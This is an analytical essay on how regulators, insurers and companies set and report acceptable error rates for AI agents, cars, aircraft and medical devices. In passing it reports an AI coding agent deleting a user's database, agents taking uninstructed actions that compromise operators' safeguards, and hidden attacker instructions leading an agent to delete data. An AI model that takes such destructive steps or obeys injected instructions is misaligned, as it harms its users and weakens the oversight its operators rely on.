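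*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments, one of which included a direct replication of an influential study. People avoided algorithms more after mistakes that a non-expert could recognize than after equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. They responded in much the same way to another person's blatant mistakes. This helps explain why a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine causes an outcry and a missed case of retinopathy doesn't, even though the patient may lose their sight.

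*Algorithm Aversion Persists* (Kilburn and Jackson, 2025) also found that experience with a decision aid reduced trust, and that letting people customize it didn't help. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates two possible causes: people may believe that an algorithm is less able than a person, or they may dislike choosing one regardless of its ability. A lower error rate could change the belief but might not affect the dislike.

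Two reviews suggest that people's willingness to accept AI depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred a human, and more strongly. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers 76,142 participants, found a small average aversion to AI. The aversion was stronger for transport and public safety than for business, and was close to zero in the most recent years.

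This pattern matches some of the differences between industries, such as the strict attitude to cars and the relaxed one to office agents. It matches the behavior of individual customers less well. Lemkin, for example, went back to Replit after its agent deleted his database. In the experiments, people could fall back on their own judgment for free, whereas Lemkin would have had to hire programmers.

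### Who pays for the harm

The break-even formula includes every loss, whoever suffers it. A company that pays for only part of the harm has an incentive to accept more errors. If the prescribing agent's owner weighed every loss, including those from doctors' errors, at a tenth of its true size, its limit would rise from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 450. A company can end up paying for only part of the harm when its contracts cap damages or when patients never discover the mistake.

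Liability law determines how much of the loss the company has to pay for. Under negligence, a victim generally has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, which is hard if experts can't explain why a model acted as it did. Under strict liability, the victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI, for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims can claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. A patient harmed by a defective prescribing agent could therefore claim under the directive, but a customer who didn't get a refund would need another kind of claim.

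In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But few people will go to a tribunal over C$800, so the threat of paying probably does little to limit small errors. The law's influence should be strongest where the harm is large, the victim is identifiable and the cause is clear.

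Plane crashes meet all these conditions, and aviation has strict limits. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would be large enough, but investigators might struggle to trace it to one model, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. A company can't lose more than it has, so once damages pass that amount, a worse disaster doesn't raise its expected costs. Liability can't produce a strict limit for losses that large unless the law also requires insurance or regulators step in.

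### What insurers cover

An insurer can price an expected error rate if it has enough data. Many insurers don't think they have enough for AI agents. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims connected with AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover with optional wording from Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies. A business with such a clause may have no cover for its agent's mistakes unless it buys a separate policy.

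The insurers worry most about correlated failure. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent went wrong, but not a single fault that caused 10,000 losses at once. The faulty update in the clinics example is a fault of this kind, and the risk is a good reason to exclude agents that share a model from coverage, even if each rarely fails.

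Some specialist policies cover agents. Armilla sells policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for certain losses if an AI system performs worse than it did when the policy began. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time at first and later only 85%, the company using it could claim. This limit is explicit, but it measures deterioration, so an agent that had always been wrong 20% of the time wouldn't trigger it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance for agents to an audit against a standard it developed. That could eventually produce common limits, though a company that sells both a standard and the insurance has an interest in certifying customers.

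### What an organization can measure

Some limits differ because some kinds of error are easier to count before release. By the rule of three, a shop could support the refund agent's 16% limit with about 19 consecutive error-free refunds. A clinic would need 7,500 consecutive error-free renewals to support a limit of 1 in 2,500. That is six times the 1,250 patients whose renewals doctors must check under Utah's signed agreement.

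Much of the contrast between medicine and transport comes from how much data is needed to measure an error rate. About a quarter of the patients in the IDx-DR trial had the disease, so 819 people were enough to estimate how often the software missed it. Road deaths are so rare that a car company would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to estimate its cars' fatality rate. Data on human drivers can be missing too. *Approach for a Reliability Proof of Autonomous Vehicles Compared to Human Drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) points to the shortage of records of human driving in comparable conditions. Medical regulators can therefore ask for an accuracy score, while transport regulators examine conduct and safety cases.

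When a risk is hard to measure, it is reasonable to ask for different evidence, but not to accept more harm. If anything, a developer that can't measure a risk well should stay further from the limit, as an engineer adds more steel to a bridge when the load is uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier developers often leave out such safety margins, although the EU's Code of Practice calls for them. The developers also differ on whether reaching a capability threshold means stopping or adding safeguards and continuing.

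Two aircraft makers with the same uncertainty face the same limit, because the regulator sets it, but two AI developers may not.

### Blame for visible harm

Regulators may also set limits to protect themselves. An official who approves a dangerous product can expect an inquiry, but is less likely to be blamed for delaying a useful one, because nobody can identify the people harmed by the delay. If regulators do this, they will be too strict, particularly about errors that make the news.

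Self-driving cars could be blamed for the deaths they are involved in without getting credit for the deaths they prevent. At the 2013 death rate, if cars 10% safer than human drivers took over a tenth of American driving, they would prevent about 350 deaths a year but be involved in roughly 3,100. Reporters could name the 3,100 people killed but not the 350 people saved. Koopman argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that stories about individual rides and crashes, rather than statistics, already drive public debate. Sunstein and Gaffe (2025) warn in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that officials who use algorithms might face serious public resistance.

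California's suspension of Cruise after one shocking crash fits the prediction that regulators who fear blame are stricter about visible harm, though the state also had good safety reasons. The FDA's acceptance of a device that missed about one diseased patient in eight fits too, because slow damage to the retina is less visible than a crash. But Utah's officials approved AI prescription renewals that could cause visible harm, and defended the programme when the state's medical board objected. Their office exists partly to encourage new technology, so they could also expect blame for blocking it. Fear of blame makes regulators attentive to the failures their own critics will notice, so it doesn't always make them strict.

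### The price of a life before AI

Regulators' limits were inconsistent long before AI agents existed. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams et al., 1995) compiles cost estimates for 587 American life-saving measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical treatments and screening, and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances. Costs also varied widely among measures from different federal agencies.

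| Agency | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | $23,000 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | $68,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $78,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $7.6 million |

The aviation regulator has the strictest numerical limit, but its measures were the cheapest. A regulator can therefore require a very low error rate without overspending. Whether it overspends depends on what the next improvement costs, and an improvement to an aircraft can protect passengers for decades.

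Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk within Reason*, blamed such differences on a tendency to overreact to rare but striking dangers and to neglect familiar ones, such as cars and diet. They listed frontier technologies among the hard-to-estimate risks that receive too much weight. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, questioned whether officials overreact. Spending more to protect people from a chemical plant than from their own diet isn't necessarily irrational, since they can choose what they eat but not where the plant is built.

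The figures also have weaknesses. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that many of the expensive environmental rules in this kind of research never took effect, so nobody spent the money. Estimates per year of life also leave out illness and damage to wildlife, which environmental rules often aim to prevent. These objections could shrink the gap between agencies considerably, but they are unlikely to explain all of a 330-fold difference, and they don't explain why measures against similar hazards differ too.

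### Which differences the stakes justify

If two organizations had to pay for all the harm they caused, had equally good evidence and were setting their error limits for the first time, any remaining difference between their limits would reflect the stakes, which are a good reason to differ. Other differences come from history or incentives, which are bad reasons.

| Difference | Main reason | Would it remain? |
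|---|---|---|
| Refunds and prescriptions | Size of the loss | Yes |
| Agents that only read data and agents that can delete it | Reversibility | Yes |
| Screening for slow eye disease and sorting urgent messages | Time to correct a miss | Yes |
| British workers and members of the public | Consent and pay | Yes, but perhaps not by a factor of ten |
| IDx-DR's sensitivity floor and its successors' higher goals | Recruitment and earlier results | No |
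| A stated probability for aircraft and none for frontier AI | Data, legal risk and competition | No |

The demand that a self-driving car be several times safer than a human driver is partly justified. People have good reason to worry about a fault that reaches every car at once, and about a risk that passengers can't control. But the demand also comes from unfamiliarity with the technology and from people's inflated opinions of their own driving. A regulator could address shared faults directly by limiting how many cars receive each software update at once, and wouldn't need to require a crash rate five times lower for that reason.

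Frontier AI is the clearest case of incentives outweighing the stakes. The possible losses are larger than in any of the other industries, people outside the companies can't opt out, and copies of a model can fail together. These are all reasons for a stricter limit than the one for aircraft, but developers haven't published any limit.

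## Whether a common vocabulary for agent risk is feasible

Organizations can have good reasons to set different limits and still describe them in the same way. People who want a "common language" for AI risk may mean any of three things: shared definitions of terms such as "risk" and "tolerance", a shared reporting format in which every organization answers the same questions about its limit but chooses its own numbers, or a single numerical limit for all organizations.

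Suppose two cities license delivery robots. If they share a vocabulary, they mean the same thing by "injury". If they also share a format, each publishes the number of injuries per 10,000 trips at which it would stop the robots, though one might choose one injury and the other five. If they share a limit, they have to choose the same number. Standards bodies haven't agreed on even a shared vocabulary, which seems the easiest of the three because it doesn't require agreement on how much harm is acceptable.

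### Competing definitions of risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses two definitions of risk. Its *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, gives guidelines for managing the risks that organizations face. The companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the effect can be good or bad and the objectives are the organization's own. India adopted this vocabulary unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment.

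The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications.

| Text | What risk means | Who decides how much is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO 31073 | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | The organization or another interested party |
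| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | The probability and severity of harm to people, property or the environment | Society, through its current values |
| NIST's framework | The probability of an event and the size of its consequences, good or bad | The organization, where no rule or guideline exists |
| AI Act, Article 9 | The probability and severity of harm, including harm to fundamental rights | Not specified |

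None of the four gives a maximum error rate. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) explains that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because tolerance depends so heavily on the use. NAIAC (2023), a committee that advised the US government on AI, concluded that the government would therefore have to define a tolerance. NIST is now revising the framework.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a number. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, requires a provider's measures to leave a remaining risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges it. The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose, so it needs a written threshold before testing. A new European standard, EN 18228, turns these requirements into a structured process, according to *Risk Management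 for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from VDE, the German electrical engineering association. A company can follow this process exactly and still choose a lax threshold.

Less prominent terms also have conflicting meanings. Guide 51 treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, but Britain's workplace safety regulator tolerates some risks far above the level it calls broadly acceptable, provided the employer has made every reasonably practicable improvement. The meaning of "exposure" varies even more. In an error rate, it is the denominator. In ISO 31073, it is the extent to which somebody is subject to an event, and in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, it is the probability of being in a situation where a fault would be dangerous.

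### How a definition can change a decision

Suppose an operator's delivery robots make 10,000 trips a year and injure two pedestrians, whose claims cost $100,000 each. The operator is willing to lose $50,000 a year to such claims. It buys insurance for a fixed premium and pays only the first $10,000 of each claim, so its expected loss from claims falls from $200,000 to $20,000.

Under ISO 31073, an operator can treat risk by sharing it through insurance. The risk that remains is within the operator's tolerance, so the robots can run. Under Guide 51, the insurance doesn't reduce the risk, because the robots still injure two people. If the city tolerates at most one injury per 10,000 trips, the robots have to stay off the pavement until the operator makes them safer.

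Ziosi and colleagues side with Guide 51 for frontier AI. They don't count risk transfer as mitigation because it doesn't itself reduce harm. An operator using ISO 31073 can reach the same conclusion if it lists pedestrian safety among its objectives, which the vocabulary permits but doesn't require.

The definition of harm can matter as much. A recruitment agent that rejects qualified women injures no one and damages no property, so a company applying Guide 51 literally would record no harm. Under Article 9, the provider must treat the same rejections as a risk to fundamental rights.

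Organizations are unlikely to agree on a single definition of risk, because each definition suits the people who use it. A finance director needs one that includes currency losses, while someone who designs a guard for a saw doesn't. Specifying whose risk is meant would be easier than creating a new standard and would remove most of the confusion. For example, "risk to pedestrians" is hard to confuse with "risk to the operator", and readers can see that an insurance policy reduces only the second.

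### Autonomy levels

Consultants and governments have begun to classify agents by how much they may do without asking for approval. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) proposed four levels in May.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read certain data and answer the user who asked | Use the answer |
| 2. Advise | Draft or recommend, without changing any system | Review every output and carry out the action |
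| 3. Act with approval | Change data, send messages, alter settings | Approve every action beforehand |
| 4. Act autonomously | Act alone within set limits | Review exceptions, logs and overall results |

Gartner recommends stricter controls at each level. At Level 4 these include "circuit breakers" that stop an agent after "threshold violations", but Gartner's announcement gives no threshold, and no error rate for any level. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or retire autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after an incident. The announcement gives no basis for the 40% figure.

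An agent's level is a poor guide to how often it does harm. Doctronic's prescription system would move from Level 3 to Level 4 when doctors stopped approving each renewal, even though the software would make the same mistakes as before. Level 3 may also protect people less than it appears to. Anthropic's testers had to approve every action, and they still let through 86% of the dangerous commands. Gartner itself warns that approvals can become less reliable when reviewers are tired or rushed.

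IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). This is more precise than Gartner's single scale, which can't describe both properties. The action-space is what the agent can reach and change, and autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to pursue a goal. An agent that follows a fixed script to transfer money has little autonomy but a dangerous action-space, while a research agent that plans its own searches but can only read has more autonomy but a safer action-space.

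IMDA also describes four degrees of human involvement, which don't match Gartner's levels. An agent that pays bills by itself but asks a person about any payment over $500 fits IMDA's third degree, in which people approve only critical steps. It doesn't fit Gartner's Level 3, where a person approves every action. A buyer who asked for a "level three" agent could therefore get one that pays most bills unsupervised or one that needs approval for every payment.

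Neither action-space nor autonomy includes an error rate. According to a guide on Mondaq, a legal news site, IMDA's factors for assessing risk do include the domain's tolerance for error, so an organization needs some idea of its tolerance before it can finish the assessment. IMDA also suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond, which could reveal reviewers who approve everything within two seconds, probably without reading it.

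### American standards for agents

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced in February, has three parts: guidelines to inform industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The announcement doesn't mention an acceptable error rate. NIST was still addressing identity in October, when it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on how to identify agents and control what they may access.

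This work could still help companies measure error rates, because a company can't count an agent's mistakes if its logs record them under the name of the employee whose account the agent used.

The closest thing to an official definition of an agent error appeared in the same month, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

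These definitions would let two developers count the same events, which they can't reliably do now. But they cover only misconduct, and most agent errors are ordinary mistakes. An agent that audits patient records and gets 25 in 100 verdicts wrong, while staying within its permissions, has caused no control incidents. The definitions also exclude actions that result mainly from an attacker's hidden instructions. If such an instruction led an agent to delete a customer's database, the deletion wouldn't count as a control incident, even though the customer would lose as much data as Replit's user did.

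The agencies tell each organization to create its own severity scores, and list such scores as an area for future work. They don't propose a denominator for error rates or a maximum rate.

### A minimal statement of tolerance

A common reporting format would have to cover what the levels and definitions leave out. Eight entries are enough to make a limit testable:

- the error
- its severity
- the exposure, with the maximum rate
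- the comparator
- the confidence required
- the oversight policy
- who bears the loss
- what triggers a halt

The table fills them in for IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease; for a car approved under the UN rules; and for Claude Sonnet 5 auditing patient records in the READY study. "Blank" means that the published limit itself has no such entry.

| Entry | Eye-disease device | Car under the UN rules | Clinical-audit agent |
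|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Clearing a patient who has the disease | Driving less safely than a competent and careful human | A wrong verdict on a patient record |
| Severity | In words only: delayed treatment of a slow disease | Left to the manufacturer | Blank |
| Exposure and maximum rate | Patients with the disease; 25% missed | Left to the manufacturer | Audit questions; 24% wrong after review |
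| Comparator | Blank | A competent and careful driver, whom the manufacturer defines | Blank |
| Confidence required | 95% interval entirely above 75% sensitivity | Left to the manufacturer | Lower end of the interval at 76% or above |
| Oversight policy | No doctor reads the images; specialists see the patients it refers | The manufacturer monitors the cars and reports critical events | Clinicians review the 30% of cases where the agent is least confident |
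| Who bears the loss | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| What triggers a halt | Blank | Blank | A new test after any material change, but no error rate |

A system that can fail in two ways needs two statements. IDx-DR's second statement would set a maximum of 22.5% for the share of healthy patients the device wrongly refers.

"Left to the manufacturer" differs from a blank because a carmaker's safety case may well contain a severity scale, a rate and a confidence level. Auditors can examine these, but the public may never see them. A published form would at least show whether one manufacturer had chosen a much worse driver as its benchmark than another had.

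### What the blanks show

The READY study contains the figures needed to fill in the comparator for the audit agent, but nobody did so. If clinicians are as accurate as the researchers assumed, a hospital that adopted the arrangement would accept about four more errors per 100 cases than if clinicians did all the work, but clinicians would review only 30 of those cases. This trade-off is easier to judge from that comparison than from a report that the agent "qualified" at 76%.

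For the eye device, the same blank hides a strength, because the 75% floor is above the sensitivity of the ophthalmologists in earlier studies.

All three statements omit who bears the loss, because the people who approve or test a system usually don't decide who pays for its mistakes. Courts, legislators and insurers decide that separately, often years later. But a supervising body can also influence who pays. Utah's AI office supervised Doctronic's pilot and objected to the company's $200 cap on damages, which gave patients a better chance of compensation if the safeguards failed.

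The missing halt triggers are the most serious gap, because a pass mark doesn't protect anyone after a system deteriorates, but they would be fairly easy to add. Suppose specialists re-examined 500 patients a year whom the eye device had cleared, and the disease was as common among the clinic's patients as it was in the trial. If the device performed as it did in the trial, about 21 of the 500 would have the disease. If its sensitivity had fallen to 75%, about 40 would. A rule that suspended the device at 30 or more cases would have less than a 5% chance of stopping a good device and less than a 5% chance of missing the deterioration. The re-examinations would cost money, which may be why nobody has offered to do them.

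A company could complete the form for a much simpler system, such as ISACA's hypothetical travel chatbot. The example already includes an error, a rough exposure and a maximum rate of 1%. It also includes part of an oversight entry, since the company wants to pass fewer than 10% of conversations to a person. It doesn't include severity, so a wrong hotel check-in time counts the same as a flight booked for the wrong month.

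### Precedents for a shared scale

Safety integrity levels are the best evidence that very different industries can share a scale. Engineers use the same four levels for a valve on a chemical reactor and a guard on a factory press, and the scale works whether exposure is measured in demands or hours. A survey by Rabanser and colleagues offers some further support. It found the same four concerns about reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial process control, despite their different technologies and tolerances for risk.

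The precedent has limits. Carmakers adapted the general standard into one of their own, with letters instead of numbers, and aviation uses a separate set of letters for software. The integrity levels also never settled how many accidents are acceptable.

The UN driving rules are a more recent success. Countries with incompatible systems for approving cars agreed on the same safety requirement and on the kinds of evidence a manufacturer must provide, partly by leaving the "competent and careful" driver undefined. This is good evidence that governments can agree on terms and on a list of questions, but weak evidence that they could agree on a number.

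### Different units of exposure

Miles, patients and invoices have nothing in common, so organizations can't share a unit, but they can still use a common format if each states its own unit. If they also report volume, readers can convert their rates into yearly totals. A refund agent that gets one refund in 100 wrong and handles 200 a day makes 500 errors in 250 working days. A coding agent that gets one task in 20 wrong but handles ten a day makes 125.

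The objection is harder to answer when the units vary within one agent's work. A coding agent's "task" might be a spelling correction or a week-long rewrite of a payment system, and a company could lower its error rate by giving the agent more spelling corrections. READY deals with this by qualifying an agent for one kind of work at a time, so some companies would have dozens of statements.

### Harms that don't convert into one another

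There is no agreed way to weigh a lost eye against a lost deposit or an unfair job rejection. Courts and insurers routinely put money values on injuries, but they disagree with one another, and many people find the practice offensive. Any single score for harm depends on a choice about how to weigh different harms, which the score itself doesn't show. Under Rabanser and colleagues' weights, four low-severity violations count as much as one high-severity violation, but a hospital might reasonably want it to take 4,000.

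A format can set a separate limit for each class of severity, as aviation regulators do, so that nobody has to decide how many minor incidents equal a crash. An organization with one budget still has to choose between preventing injuries and preventing billing errors, but it can make that choice itself, knowing both rates.

Classes do shift the argument to where the boundaries between them should lie, and Boeing's misjudged "major" classification shows how much can depend on them. The severity entry would probably take longest to standardize, as the American agencies' decision to postpone it suggests.

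### The legal danger of a written limit

Companies have reason to fear writing statements like "we accept two injuries per 10,000 trips", because an injured pedestrian's lawyer could use them as evidence. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors to six people burned in a car fire. The evidence included a 1973 memo in which a company engineer estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. A judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors punished a carmaker more heavily when the company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save.

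Aircraft makers write down probabilities of catastrophe for every new design at fairly little risk to themselves, because a regulator sets the limit. Their documents show that they met a public rule, whereas the GM memo looked like a private bargain over other people's lives. A regulator that required every robot operator to file a statement would protect them all in a similar way, since no operator would stand out for having one. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems in the EU to write thresholds anyway.

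This reply doesn't apply to an American company that has no regulator for its agents. Such a company has an incentive to keep its tolerance vague, so a voluntary format would probably attract mostly statements about harmless errors. For example, the company might publish its limit on misspelled names but not its limit on injuries.

### Levels as marketing labels

Car companies advertise "Level 2+" driver assistance, although the engineering standard that defines the levels has no Level 2+. The standard's levels describe how much of the driving a system does, and a higher level doesn't mean a lower crash rate. Manufacturers of industrial sensors similarly advertise "SIL 3" products, although a safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole protective system, including the valve and the wiring. Vendors could advertise a "Level 4 agent" in the same way, and a customer might easily take the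 label for a mark of quality when it means that nobody approves the agent's actions.

Guide 51 sensibly discourages using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives, because readers may take them as a promise that nothing can go wrong. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", for example. The equivalent for agents would be to state the error rate instead of a level, such as "misses up to 25% of patients with the disease".

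Companies can make an error rate look better by choosing a favorable denominator, for instance by dividing missed cases by everyone tested instead of by the patients who have the disease. A common reporting format therefore works better if each industry sets a standard denominator for each of its main errors. Eye-screening companies would all report misses per diseased patient, and robotaxi companies would all report injuries per mile.

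### Why a common limit doesn't follow

A single error limit for all agents would either allow serious harm in some uses or make agents not worth using in others. In the invented figures for refunds and prescriptions, the shop breaks even at an error rate of 16% and the clinic at 1 in 2,500. If the clinic adopted the shop's limit, 1,000 prescription renewals could include 160 errors, and the 80 that went uncaught would do $24 million of harm. To meet the clinic's limit, the shop would have to check nearly every refund by hand, which would use up the $3 the agent saves on each.

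A limit on expected harm in money would treat them more equally, but it could rule out agents that are safer than the people they would replace. Suppose no agent may cause more than $1 of expected harm per task. The doctors in the example make one uncaught error in 10,000 renewals, and each error causes $300,000 of harm, so they cause an average of $30 of harm per renewal. An agent that caused an average of $10 would exceed the limit, and patients would go back to doctors who cause three times as much harm.

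Shared limits make sense where the errors, their severity and the exposure are the same. Two retinal-screening devices look for the same disease in the same kind of patient, so the FDA could set one minimum sensitivity for both without setting limits for agents that issue refunds or drive cars.
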